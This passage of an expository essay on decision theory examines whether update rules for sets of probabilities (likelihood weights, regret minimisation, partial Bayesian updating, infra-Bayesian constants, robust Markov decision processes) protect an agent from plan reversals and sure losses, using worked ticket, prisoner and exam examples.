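| Likelihood weights | $0.18 | $0.30 |

The agent without weights sells at a guaranteed loss, which can reach almost $0.17 at other prices. The agent with weights sells only above $0.67, the highest price it would have paid. The figures are the same if X = 0, so weighting removes this loss.

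Weighted maxmin is less reliable here, because whether a bettor can exploit the agent depends on how much money the agent started with. Suppose an agent follows Chateauneuf and Faro's rule with likelihood weights, measures utility by its wealth in dollars, and sets its threshold too low to discard any distributions. If it starts with $0.60 and spends it all on the ticket, its expected wealth after seeing X is zero under one of the distributions, and zero divided by any weight is still zero. The agent then sells the ticket for $0.10. If it had started with $2, its expected wealth under the same distribution would be $1.40, which becomes $4.20 when divided by the distribution's weight of 1/3. That distribution is no longer the worst case, so the agent keeps the ticket.

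### Signals that weights handle badly

A small change to the ticket problem brings back the sure loss. Suppose the agent also knows that each value of X has a probability of 1/2. Every distribution then predicts the signal equally well, so the weights all stay at 1 and likelihood updating is the same as measure-by-measure updating. After either signal, the probability that Y = 1 can be anything from 1/3 to 1. The agent will now sell the ticket for anything above $0.60. Before the signal, it would have paid almost $0.67, so a bettor can make a sure profit of nearly $0.07.

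*Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) studies sets of this kind, in which all the priors make the same predictions about the data, so an agent cannot learn from the data which prior is more plausible. In the ticket problem, seeing X many times would not help an agent that never saw Y, but seeing both would eventually reveal how they are related.

Weights can create a sure loss. In the three prisoners problem, an agent that minimises unweighted regret values the ticket on A's survival at $0.33 both before and after the guard names B or C. An agent that uses likelihood weights starts from the same value. If the guard then names B, the highest weight goes to the distribution under which he always names B when he can, because that distribution made his answer most probable. Under it, A has a 1/2 chance of living, and the agent now values the ticket at $0.50. The same happens if the guard names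 C. The agent is therefore certain to lose money on the same trades as an agent that follows Dempster's rule.

The agent treats the guard's answer as evidence about the guard's habits, which is reasonable for either answer taken alone. But the agent could have known in advance that the two answers would support opposite conclusions about those habits and that both would raise the value of the ticket.

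### A student who changes her mind

Halpern and Leung themselves give an example in which weights fail to prevent a reversal. A student will play today, and tomorrow she can either study for an exam or play again. The exam may be hard or easy, and short or long. After the first day, she will learn whether it is hard, but not whether it is long. Her weighted set has two distributions, P and Q.

| | Hard, short | Hard, long | Easy, short | Easy, long |
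|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability under P (weight 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Probability under Q (weight 0.6) | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Regret from studying tomorrow | 1 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Regret from playing again | 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

Beforehand, the weighted regret is 1.0 for studying and 1.2 for playing again, so she plans to study. If she learns that the exam is hard, the weight of Q falls to 0.2, and the weighted regret is 1.0 for studying and 0.6 for playing. If she learns that it is easy, she drops P, which had ruled out an easy exam, and Q gets a weight of 1. The weighted regret is then 2.5 for studying and 1.5 for playing. She plays in both cases, although she could have worked out on the first day that she would.

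Splitting the original regrets by the difficulty of the exam shows why:

| | From hard exams | From easy exams | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying, under P | 1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Studying, under Q | 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Playing, under P | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Playing, under Q | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

For both hard and easy exams, studying has a worse worst case than playing. But studying's two worst cases come from different distributions, so beforehand they cannot occur together, whereas playing's can because both come from Q. In the prediction problem, the worst cases after the two signals likewise could not occur together.

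### Charging for a change of plan

Halpern and Leung do not consider whether anyone could profit from the student's reversal. Suppose she has arranged to play on both days, and a third party charges her a fee for each change of plan, measured in the same units as her regrets. Whether the third party could profit depends on which options she has, because regret compares each option with the others available, and every new offer adds an option.

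If she considers each offer by itself, the third party can guarantee that she loses. At a fee of 0.1, switching to the plan to study has a weighted regret of 1.10, compared with 1.16 for declining, so she pays. The next day, she can pay 0.3 to switch back. If the exam is hard, switching back has a weighted regret of 0.66, compared with 0.70 for studying. If it is easy, switching back has 1.65, compared with 2.35 for studying. She pays in both cases and returns to her original arrangement, having paid 0.4 in total. She would pay up to 1/7 for the first change and, whatever she learns, up to 1/3 for the second, so the third party can take almost 0.48.

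Keeping the earlier options in her menu does not protect her. If she still compares her choices with the free option of never having switched, she will pay as much as 1 to switch back after either result, because a higher fee no longer lowers the standard she measures her regret against. Telling her about the second offer in advance does not help by itself either. One of Halpern and Leung's axioms requires that her ranking of the existing options stay the same when she gains an option that is not strictly best in any state. Paying to switch and then to switch back is such an option, because she could get the same result for free.

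She avoids the loss if she foresees that she will switch back, because she then has no reason to pay for the first change. However, Halpern and Leung point out that foresight is harder to define for regret than for maxmin, because one must decide whether an agent should feel regret about plans it knows it would not carry out. Both answers seem defensible to them, and the choice can affect what the agent does. They left open how to define consistent planning for regret.

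Minimising regret can also cause losses that have nothing to do with learning, because the agent's choice depends on which options it compares. In the race between three unknown horses, an agent that minimises regret makes the same certain loss as one that uses the midpoint rule if a bettor offers it the $0.45 tickets one at a time. Whatever the agent already owns, buying the next ticket has a highest expected regret of $0.45 and refusing has one of $0.55, so it buys all three. If it knew about all three offers from the start and compared every combination, it would buy nothing, because that has a highest expected regret of $0.55, compared with $0.90 for buying all three. A maxmin agent does not have this problem as long as its set of probabilities does not change, so minimising regret is riskier for an agent that cannot predict what it will be offered.

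### Forgone options and rectangular weights

Halpern and Leung identify two requirements for avoiding reversals. One is that the agent must go on comparing its choices with options it has already passed up, even though it can no longer take them. They illustrate this with an explanation of procrastination. Suppose a student can study for two days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both days. With numbers that fit their conditions, the utilities are:

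| Plan | Easy exam | Hard exam | Highest regret, all three plans | Highest regret, last two plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study on both days | 0 | 8 | 6 | – |
| Play, then study | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Play on both days | 6 | 3 | 5 | 1 |

The student plans to play on the first day and study on the second. By the second day, she can no longer study on both days. If she leaves that option out of the comparison, she prefers to play again, but if she keeps it in, she studies as planned. Likewise, the diner in the restaurant example would order the rice if the Italian meal still counted. Halpern and Leung prove that an agent that minimises weighted regret never reverses its plans if its menu stays fixed and it learns nothing new.

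Many decision theorists regard this as irrational, because an option that is no longer available cannot affect what happens. Halpern and Leung reply with two decision problems that offer the same choices at the second step but differ in what the agent gave up at the first. The best initial plan for each problem requires opposite choices at the second step. An agent that ignores what it gave up cannot tell the problems apart at that point, so it must abandon its plan in one of them. Halpern and Leung also cite Takashi Hayashi's result that, if forgone options are ignored, a regret-minimising agent can be consistent only if it holds a single probability at every time after the first.

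People sometimes compare a job offer with the career they might have had, but to make such comparisons, an artificial agent would have to store every option it has declined. Halpern and Leung accept that an agent may have practical reasons to ignore some plans, since comparing fewer is easier.

The other requirement applies when the agent learns something, and it concerns the weighted set itself. The agent must get the same regret whether it evaluates a plan as a whole or in stages. To do it in stages, it works out the weighted regret after each possible result, averages these using each distribution's probabilities for the results, multiplies by that distribution's weight and takes the highest figure. The student with the short or long exam fails this test:

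| | Evaluated as a whole | Evaluated in stages |
|---|---|---|
| Studying tomorrow | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Playing again | 1.2 | 0.72 |

The figure of 1.2 for studying comes from Q, as 0.6 × (1/3 × 1.0 + 2/3 × 2.5). When the plans are evaluated in stages, playing is better from the start.

Halpern and Leung show that a weighted version of rectangularity guarantees agreement. The set must contain every combination of one member's weight and its probabilities for the results, a second member's probabilities after one result, and a third member's after the other, with the last two scaled by their updated weights. It may instead contain the same combination with a higher weight. Two further conditions ensure that each result can affect the agent's regret and that evaluating in stages never gives too low a figure. The student's set fails because it has no distribution with a weight of 0.6 that gives a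 hard exam the same probability as Q does but makes it certain that a hard exam would be short.

The agent's plans do not reverse if the menu stays fixed and the weighted set is rectangular in this sense and suitably closed and convex. This is consistent with Epstein and Le Breton's theorem because regret violates one of the theorem's assumptions, roughly that the agent's view of which event is more likely should not depend on the prizes at stake. But Halpern and Leung acknowledge that rectangularity often fails in practice.

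### Discarding implausible distributions

An agent can remove a distribution from the set once that distribution has predicted badly enough, instead of reducing its influence. In *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, Kovach (2015) describes Kate, who asks three experts whether the economy will grow, stay constant or shrink. She then learns that unemployment has risen, which rules out growth.

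| Expert | Probability of no growth | Relative to the best predictor | Probability of shrinking, after the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5/12 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Second | 10/12 | 0.91 | 0.20 |
| Third | 11/12 | 1 | 0.64 |

Measure-by-measure updating keeps all three experts, while maximum likelihood updating keeps only the third, even though the second predicted the evidence nearly as well. Kovach finds both responses too extreme and proposes partial Bayesian updating, which keeps every distribution whose relative success reaches a threshold. A threshold of 0 gives measure-by-measure updating, and a threshold of 1 gives maximum likelihood updating. Epstein and Schneider had used a fixed threshold, but Kovach lets it depend on the evidence, so Kate can discard fewer distributions when the source seems unreliable.

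In Kate's case, a threshold of 0.5 removes the first expert, but the range stays at 0.20 to 0.64 because the second expert now agrees with the first. Likelihood updating merges the two and gives the result a weight of 0.91.

Halpern and Leung object that the threshold is a new and somewhat arbitrary parameter. Judging by the ticket and prisoner problems, it also seems hard to choose well. For a naive maxmin agent in the ticket problem, the ticket's lowest expected value after either signal is $0 with a threshold of 1/3 or less, $0.33 with a threshold of 0.5, and $0.63 with a threshold of 0.9. The agent was willing to pay up to $0.67, so it is still exposed to a sure loss at any threshold below 1.

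In the three prisoners problem, a threshold above 3/4 puts the whole range of probabilities for A's survival above 1/3 after either answer. With a threshold of 0.8, for example, the range is 0.375 to 0.5. An agent that trades only when every remaining distribution favours the trade is normally safe from a sure loss, but with this threshold it will sell a ticket on A's survival for $0.35 before the answer and buy it back for $0.36 afterwards, losing $0.01 whichever answer it hears.

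Discarding distributions also makes the order of the evidence matter. Kovach gives an example with four possible states, whose probabilities depend on an unknown number β between 0 and 1/8:

| State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1/4 − β | 1/4 + 2β | 1/4 − β |

Suppose an agent that uses maximum likelihood first learns that state 4 is false. This evidence is most probable if β is 1/8, so the agent keeps only that distribution. When it then learns that state 3 is also false, it gives state 1 a probability of 2/3. If it had learned both facts at once, it would have concluded that β is 0 and given state 1 a probability of 1/2. The early evidence has too much influence because the agent cannot recover a discarded distribution. Likelihood updating avoids this by keeping every value of β and giving each a weight.

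Some rules can reject a better predictor and keep a worse one. Relative maximum likelihood, which the economist Xiaoyu Cheng proposed, moves the whole set part of the way towards the best predictors and then conditions the resulting set on the evidence. In one of Kovach's examples, it rejects a distribution that gave the evidence a probability of 80% and keeps one that gave it 65%.

A statistician may instead rebuild the set around the latest estimate each time data arrive. *The Price of Relearning* (Yanç, 2026) gives an example in which an agent's probability for a hypothesis H ranges from 0.3 to 0.7. The agent then sees a signal that has probability 0.8 if H is true and 0.2 if H is false. Measure-by-measure updating gives a new range of 0.63 to 0.90, but the agent rebuilds its range as 0.7 to 0.9. It can take either a sure 0.3 or a bet that wins 1 if H is true and loses 1 if H is false.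 The bet's lowest expected value is 0.26 under the updated set and 0.40 under the rebuilt one. A maxmin agent therefore plans to take the sure 0.3 but then takes the bet.

Conditioning on a signal multiplies the odds of H by the same factor under every distribution. The ratio of the highest odds in the set to the lowest therefore stays the same, so a set in which that ratio shrinks cannot have come from conditioning the earlier set. Yanç assumes that evidence can be arbitrarily weak and can point in any direction, and proves that rebuilt sets can always match the conditioned ones and also shrink to the truth only if they contained a single distribution all along. An agent that narrows its set as it learns must therefore depart from measure-by-measure updating, though this changes its choices only in some decisions.

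Lim and Park show that to remain consistent with a plan that minimises its worst-case loss, an agent must condition only the least favourable prior, which is the distribution an opponent would choose against the best plan. In the prediction problem, this is the distribution that makes X and Y independent, so conditioning on X leaves the probability of Y = 1 at 2/3. The agent keeps this distribution because of the decision it faces, regardless of how well the distribution predicted the evidence.

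Kovach notes that if the set is rectangular, measure-by-measure updating, maximum likelihood and partial Bayesian updating all give the same result. Likelihood updating does too if every distribution starts with a weight of 1, because for any view about what follows a signal, a rectangular set contains a distribution that combines that view with the highest available probability for the signal. Every view therefore keeps a weight of 1. For the coin, a rectangular set would allow the bias to change from toss to toss, so earlier tosses would not help predict the next one. An agent that starts with equal weights can therefore learn from a signal by reweighting only if its set is not rectangular for that signal, and then it may reverse its plans.

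## The case for counting what would have happened otherwise

The student with the exam abandons her plan because, once she learns that the exam is hard, she stops counting what she would have lost under the plan if it had been easy. In the ticket problem, a naive maxmin agent likewise ignores the value of X that it did not see. Likelihood weights do not correct this, because they measure how well each distribution predicted the evidence, not how well the agent's plan would have done under that distribution if the evidence had been different. Some decision theorists, and more recently some AI researchers, have concluded that a consistent agent must keep counting outcomes that the evidence has ruled out.

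### Carrying out the original plan

The simplest approach is to choose a plan once and then carry it out, which the philosopher Edward McClennen called resolute choice. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* illustrates this with an example from the economist Peter Hammond. Someone would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and then stop, and would rather never take it than become an addict. Once addicted, they will prefer to continue. A naive agent starts and becomes an addict, while a sophisticated agent foresees this and never starts. A resolute agent starts and then stops, as planned. In the ticket problem, a resolute maxmin agent buys the ticket for $0.60 and keeps it after either signal.

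The drug example also shows why people doubt that resolute choice is possible, because the agent has to stop when it wants to continue. Jaffray (1999) responds to this doubt with a compromise in *Rational Decision Making With Imprecise Probabilities*. The agent lists the plans that no other plan dominates and works backwards through its decisions. At each decision, it uses its preferences at that point to compare how the remaining plans continue, and strikes out any plan whose continuation is worse than the best one by more than a fixed amount. It then adopts the best plan left.

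In the ticket problem, once a maxmin agent has seen X, it values keeping the ticket at $0 and selling it at $0.10. If it is willing to sacrifice $0.10 by its later standards, it can buy the ticket and keep it. If it is only willing to sacrifice less than that, it rules out every plan that involves keeping the ticket. The plan of buying and always selling was never a candidate, because it loses money for certain, so the agent does not buy.

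The economist Mark Machina questioned whether the agent has to act against its preferences at all. The usual way to evaluate a later choice is to cut off the part of the decision tree that still lies ahead and treat it as a new problem. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) calls this "snipping" and argues that it is a mistake for agents that do not maximise expected utility. For them, the value of an outcome can depend on what would have happened otherwise, so a risk they took still matters even if nothing came of it.

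In a later version of Machina's proposal, the agent's preferences still take into account the branches of the decision tree that it didn't reach. Suppose the agent planned g and has learned E. It now prefers option f to option h if and only if it originally preferred the plan "f if E, otherwise g" to the plan "h if E, otherwise g". An agent with these preferences carries out its plan willingly.

### Updating only some of the distributions

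Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, ask whether a maxmin agent can follow its plans and still hold an ordinary set of probabilities after each piece of evidence. In their version of Ellsberg's urn, 40 of 120 balls are black and the rest are red or yellow. The agent's probabilities for red range from 1/4 to 5/12. Someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If the ball is not yellow, the agent bets on black or red and wins 1 if correct. If it is yellow, the agent gets a fixed payment of either 0 or 1.

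| | Yellow pays 0 | Yellow pays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected payoff, plan to bet on black | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Lowest expected payoff, plan to bet on red | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Probability of black if not yellow, measure-by-measure updating | 0.44 to 0.57 | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| Probability of black if not yellow, Hanany and Klibanoff's rule | 0.50 to 0.57 | 0.44 to 0.50 |

Under measure-by-measure updating, the agent bets on black in both cases, since the lowest probability is 0.44 for black and 0.43 for red. It therefore reverses its plan when yellow pays 1. Hanany and Klibanoff's rule conditions only some of the distributions. The agent must keep at least one under which the planned bet is still best after the evidence, and it can add others that rate that bet at least as highly. The last row gives the widest ranges this rule allows, and the agent carries out both plans when it uses them.

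The agent's updated beliefs therefore depend on its plan, and they also depend on its other options. Suppose the agent can also choose a bet that pays 19/36, or about 0.53, whether the ball is black or red. The original plans are still best, but the allowed range for the probability of black shrinks to 0.53–0.57 if yellow pays 0 and to 0.44–0.47 if yellow pays 1. These ranges do not overlap, although the original set of probabilities and the evidence are the same in both cases. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that if a consistent rule always leaves a maxmin agent with an ordinary set of probabilities, its updates must depend on the available options.

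Suppose that, in the ticket problem, every distribution in the set gives each signal at least some small probability. If the bettor is going to offer $0.10 for the ticket, the widest allowed range for the probability that Y = 1 is 0.10 to 1 after either signal. If the offer is going to be $0.30, the range is 0.30 to 1. This is odd because the bettor's price changes what the agent appears to believe about Y, even though it is not evidence about Y. Hanany and Klibanoff present their rules as ways of updating preferences, which makes this easier to accept, but the resulting sets are poor summaries of the evidence.

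### A scaled distribution and a constant

Infra-Bayesianism, a mathematical framework for studying artificial learning and intelligence (*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*), stores the extra information separately. The AI researchers Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed it for agents that cannot hold an exact model of their environment. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version for problems with finitely many outcomes.

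In this version, a belief is a set of pairs (λμ, b). The first part is a probability distribution μ multiplied by a scale λ, and the second is a constant b. Neither λ nor b can be negative. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the value of an option f is

value of f = min over pairs of [λ × (expected utility of f under μ) + b]

An ordinary credal set corresponds to a set of pairs in which every scale is 1 and every constant is 0, so the agent starts out as a maxmin agent.

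Suppose it then learns that L is true, and let g be the utility its plan would have produced if L had been false. The agent updates each pair as follows:

(λμ, b) → (λμ on L, b + λ × (expected utility of g outside L under μ))

The first part keeps μ's probability for each outcome in L. The agent does not rescale these probabilities to add up to 1, so the scale falls to λ times the probability of L. The constant increases by the expected utility the plan would have yielded in the excluded outcomes, weighted by their original probabilities.

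The agent then renormalises the whole set. Let v₀ be the updated value of an option that yields 0 throughout L, and v₁ the updated value of one that yields 1 throughout L. The agent subtracts v₀ from every constant and divides both parts of every pair by v₁ − v₀. This gives a certain 0 a value of 0 and a certain 1 a value of 1. Every option's value changes by the same formula, so their ranking stays the same. If v₀ and v₁ are equal, nothing the agent does can affect its worst case, and the update is undefined.

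It is easy to show that this rule is consistent. Before renormalisation, the updated value of f is

min over pairs of [λ × (expected utility of f on L) + λ × (expected utility of g outside L) + b]

This equals the value that the plan "f if L, otherwise g" had before the evidence. The agent therefore ranks its options as it originally ranked the corresponding plans, which Machina's approach requires, so a plan that was best beforehand is still best. Hanany and Klibanoff's result does not rule this out, because the updated belief is no longer an ordinary set of probabilities. Once the agent has the constants, it needs to know what g was but not the other options on the menu.

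If the agent has only one distribution, the constant adds the same amount to every option and cannot affect the choice. The rule then reduces to ordinary conditioning, so a Bayesian can safely ignore what would have happened otherwise.

### The ticket problem with constants

Every distribution in the ticket problem's credal set is a mixture of four extreme ones, and every option has its lowest value at one of these four. Suppose the agent owns the ticket, has seen X = 1, and would have kept the ticket if X had been 0. The table shows the agent's four pairs before renormalisation, in dollars.

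| Distribution | Scale | Constant | Keep the ticket | Sell it for $0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y always match | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.07 |
| X and Y always differ | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| X is always 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| X is always 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Lowest value | | | 0.67 | 0.07 |

If X and Y always differ, the ticket is now worthless, but the agent would have collected $1 whenever X was 0. The constant of $0.67 accounts for this. Keeping the ticket is therefore worth $0.67 in every row, while selling is worth only $0.07 if X and Y always match. So the agent keeps the ticket, and by symmetry it also keeps it after X = 0. It was right to pay $0.60, and the bettor cannot make a guaranteed profit.

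Unlike a sophisticated maxmin agent, this agent also has no reason to pay someone to withhold the signal, because it would keep the ticket anyway. Hanany and Klibanoff point out that information is guaranteed to have non-negative value only if an agent is dynamically consistent.

Constants also prevent the sure loss that the inert agent suffers on the hundredth toss of a coin. An agent that counts what its ticket would have been worth after other sequences of tosses will not sell it for less than $0.50, whereas the inert agent sold its ticket for $0.30.

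### What a weight leaves out

The scale already serves as a likelihood weight, since it is proportional to the probability that the distribution gave to the evidence. Halpern and Leung likewise treat a weighted distribution as a single measure whose total can be less than 1. A maxmin agent also needs the constant, which contains different information.

Suppose the agent used the scales in the table without the constants, and set aside the distribution that ruled out X = 1. If X and Y always differ, keeping the ticket would be worth $0 and selling it $0.03. These would be the two options' lowest values, so the agent would sell. Maxmin has this problem whenever small weights multiply positive utilities. The constant solves it by restoring the value that the plan would have had in the cases that were more likely under the distribution.

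The difference is clearest when the agent knows that each value of X has a probability of 1/2, which is the case where likelihood weights fail to prevent a sure loss. All the scales are then 1/2 after either signal, but the constants range from $0.17 to $0.50, depending on how often Y = 1 when the other signal appears. Selling the ticket for $0.61 after one signal and keeping it after the other can be worth as little as about $0.47, while always keeping it is worth at least $0.67. An agent that uses the constants therefore refuses the $0.61 that an agent minimising weighted regret would accept.

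### When regret needs no constant

For an agent that minimises weighted regret, the constant would be the weighted expected regret from the excluded outcomes. That regret is zero under every distribution if the agent had no choice in those outcomes, or if its plan was the best available option in each of them. Halpern and Leung's menu-dependent axiom covers only cases where the agent had no choice in the excluded outcomes, so likelihood updating satisfies the axiom without a constant.

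The student has a choice on both branches. Suppose she planned to study whatever she learned, and now hears that the exam is hard. Her plan's weighted regret from easy exams is 0 under P and 1.0 under Q. When she adds these constants to the regret from hard exams, studying totals 1.0 under both distributions, while playing totals 0 under P and 1.6 under Q, so she studies. If she hears that the exam is easy, studying and playing tie at 1.0. This is consistent with her ranking beforehand, when the plan to study only for a hard exam was as good as the plan to study for either.

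*Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2009) extends its authors' account of consistent updating to regret-based models. An agent also doesn't need constants if its weighted set meets Halpern and Leung's version of rectangularity. The same is true for maxmin agents. If the set is rectangular for the evidence, the version of Hanany and Klibanoff's rule that keeps the most distributions is the same as measure-by-measure updating.

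### Outcomes that can no longer occur

Critics will object that an agent that has seen X = 1 has no reason to care what would have happened if X had been 0. Their case is stronger if the bettor offers $0.95. An agent that would have kept the ticket after X = 0 refuses this too, as it would any offer below $1. Its worst case for selling is that X and Y always match, which would make the ticket certain to pay. But as far as the agent knows, the ticket could also be certain to pay nothing, so $0.95 looks like a very good price.

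The agent can reply that a low price is just as tempting after X = 0, and that accepting it after both signals guarantees a loss. Considering both branches together lets the agent use its knowledge that Y = 1 two-thirds of the time. This reply is convincing if the agent faces the problem repeatedly. If it buys 300 such tickets and keeps them all, about 200 will pay, however X and Y are related. The gains after one signal then make up for the losses after the other.

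This argument is less convincing for a single ticket. The $0.67 is guaranteed for the plan as a whole, which does not mean that the ticket the agent now holds has a two-thirds chance of paying. An agent that cares only about this ticket can agree that its plan was the best one to make and still ask why it should carry it out, which is the point of Elga's comparison with a rule against breaking mirrors. Avoiding a sure loss is not a sufficient answer, because a sophisticated agent with no ticket can do that by declining to buy. It gives up an expected $0.07, and some people would accept that to ignore outcomes that cannot occur.

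Consistency also preserves any mistakes in the original set. If the agent later realises that it left out a plausible relation between X and Y, it has much less reason to follow its old plan, and the update rule does not specify how to make a new one.

### What the agent would have done

To calculate the constants, the agent has to know what it would have done after the other signal. The next table gives the lowest value of each complete plan when the bettor offers $0.10 whichever signal appears.

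| | Keep after X = 0 | Sell after X = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep after X = 1 | $0.67 | $0.07 |
| Sell after X = 1 | $0.07 | $0.10 |

If the agent assumes it would have kept the ticket after the other signal, it does best to keep it now. But if it assumes it would have sold, it does best to sell, because $0.10 is more than $0.07. It has already paid $0.60, so it then loses $0.50 for certain. Both assumptions are self-confirming, so the update rule alone does not prevent the sure loss. The agent also has to choose the best complete plan before it sees the signal and use that plan as g.

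*Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1993) studies rules that assume, by convention, what the agent would have received if the evidence had been false. As Pires explains, one of these rules assumes the best possible prize, so the evidence always comes as a disappointment. This rule is maximum likelihood updating. It works in the ticket problem, where the agent values the ticket at $0.67 after either signal, but it creates the same sure loss as Dempster's rule in the three prisoners problem, so a convention cannot replace the agent's actual plan.

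Using the original plan also helps when offers come as a surprise. Suppose the plan's worst-case expected value is at least $0. After receiving a signal, the agent accepts unforeseen trades only if they would not lower the worst-case expected value of the whole plan, assuming the plan stays the same after every other signal. Under a distribution where the original plan does worst, the trades accepted after each signal must then have a non-negative expected value, and so must all of them together. The agent therefore cannot suffer a sure loss. A sophisticated maxmin agent has no such protection against offers it does not foresee.

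The drawback is that the agent can refuse a good offer. If the bettor unexpectedly offers $0.95 for the ticket and would have done so after either signal, selling in both cases is worth $0.95, while keeping the ticket in both is worth $0.67. But selling after only one signal has a lowest value of about $0.63, so an agent that holds the rest of its plan fixed refuses the offer. To accept, it would have to revise its plan for the signal it did not see.

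### What the agent has to store

The constants take up little memory. Aryal and colleagues point out that the update is linear and so creates no new extreme points, so the agent needs to store only the extreme pairs it started with. The ticket problem has four such pairs, and each needs one extra number. Once the agent has added the value of the excluded outcomes to the constants, it does not have to remember those outcomes individually.

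Calculating the constants is harder. At each update, the agent needs the expected utility of its plan across the cases the evidence has just ruled out, so it needs a plan for them. Twenty binary signals have more than a million possible sequences. Rules that use ordinary sets have similar requirements. Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom (2011), in *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs*, provide algorithms that they describe as easy to implement, but the agent must supply the payoffs that were available, the plan it originally chose, or both.

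An agent with constants also has to store its original set if its goals might change. A Bayesian can use the same updated probabilities for any later decision, but the constants measure the utility of one plan. In the ticket problem, under the renormalised pairs after X = 1, the agent's ticket is worth $1 and a ticket that pays $1 if Y = 0 is worth $0. As probabilities, these values would mean that Y is certainly 1, which the agent has no reason to believe. They correctly rank the agent's choices given what it would have done after X = 0, but anyone who wanted to know how likely Y = 1 is would need the original set.

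## Artificial agents built to hold sets of probabilities

The ticket problem requires an agent that holds a set of probabilities, updates it between two choices, and recalculates the worst case at the second choice. Engineers have built several kinds of system that hold explicit sets, but most lack one of the other two features. Robust controllers usually settle their whole policy in advance, and classifiers usually make one prediction per case. The infra-Bayesian agent of Aryal and colleagues updates its set as it acts, but only in problems too simple for it to reverse a plan.

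### Robust reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning usually models the world as a Markov decision process. At each step the world is in some state, the agent picks an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state and the reward. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent knows only a set that contains the true transition probabilities. It looks for the policy with the highest worst-case expected total reward across the set, so it is a maxmin agent with a credal set. Engineers often build the set from data, for example by including every transition probability within a certain distance of the observed frequency.

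*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) traces the idea to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. The field became active in the mid-2000s, when Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, published methods for solving such problems. Their methods assume a rectangular set, which here means that the transition probabilities for one state-action pair do not limit those for any other. A weaker version requires independence only between states, so the probabilities for different actions in the same state can be linked.

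Rectangularity makes the problem tractable. An agent solves an ordinary Markov decision process with the Bellman equation, which expresses the value of each state in terms of the states that might follow it. The robust version takes the worst case separately in each state, which is correct only if the set contains a model that combines these worst cases. Grand-Clément proves that the robust equation is correct for all rewards, starting points and discount rates only if the set, once its mixtures are added, is rectangular between states. Without that condition, finding the worst case for even a single fixed policy can be as hard as deciding whether a network has a round trip that visits every node exactly once. According to *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026), approximating the worst case is NP-hard too.

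Plan reversals can also occur in these models. In an example adapted from Grand-Clément, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability, sees which one it is in, and makes a single choice. The rewards in both states depend on the same unknown parameter p, which lies between 0 and 1.

| State | Action | Expected reward if p = 0 | Expected reward if p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Left | 1 | 0 |
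| A | Right | −1 | −1 |
| B | Left | 0 | 0 |
| B | Right | −1 | 1 |

Before the agent sees its state, the best plan is to go left in state A and toss a fair coin in state B. This has an expected reward of 1/4 whatever p is. But if the agent recalculates in state B, the coin toss has a worst case of −1/2, so it goes left for a certain 0. Always going left guarantees only 0 from the outset. The reversal has the same cause as in the ticket problem. The worst value of p is 1 in state A and 0 in state B, but p cannot be both.

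A designer could make the set rectangular by letting p differ between the two states. The agent would then plan to go left in both states and would carry out the plan, but it would lose the guarantee of 1/4. Grand-Clément shows that, among compact, convex sets, only those that are rectangular between states always allow a single policy that is best from every starting point, so this trade-off is general.

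### What caution costs

Another of Grand-Clément's examples illustrates how much an agent can lose by assuming too much independence. An agent keeps returning to a junction with two exits. One exit leads to a room with a reward of 1 and the other to a room with no reward, but the agent does not know which is which. If rewards lose 10% of their value with each step, always choosing the exit to the reward gives a return of 4.74. The next table gives the highest expected return the agent can guarantee under each of three assumptions.

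| Assumption | Best policy | Guaranteed return |
|---|---|---|
| One exit is good and always stays good | Toss a coin once, then use what it learned | 4.29 |
| One exit is good, but which one may change between visits | Toss a coin on every visit | 2.37 |
| Each exit may be good or bad independently of the other | Any | 0 |

In the second case, Grand-Clément notes, there is "no value in learning". The assumptions give an imaginary adversary different powers, much like the bookie who chooses a distribution before or after seeing X. If the adversary can choose again after seeing the current state, any set is equivalent to the smallest set containing it that is rectangular between states. If the adversary can also wait to see the agent's action, the set is equivalent to a larger one in which different actions are independent too.

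Maxmin can discourage learning even if the world never changes. Suppose the first exit leads to the good room with a fixed probability p, the second does so with probability 1 − p, and p can be anything from 0 to 1. The guaranteed return falls back to 2.37, because p might be 1/2, in which case there is nothing to learn. A policy that tries one exit, then keeps using it if it worked and permanently switches to the other if it didn't, earns an average of p² + (1 − p)² on each later visit. This is more than the 1/2 that tossing a coin earns, unless p is 1/2, when they are equal. Maxmin still ranks the two policies equally, and the standard algorithms, which look for a policy that ignores the past, return the coin toss.

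A controller with a fixed rectangular set avoids the sure loss in the ticket problem, but it can lose this protection if engineers re-estimate the set as new data arrive and then compute a new policy. The controller could then reverse its plans, like the agent in Yanç's example that rebuilt its range after each signal.

### Controllers without rectangular sets

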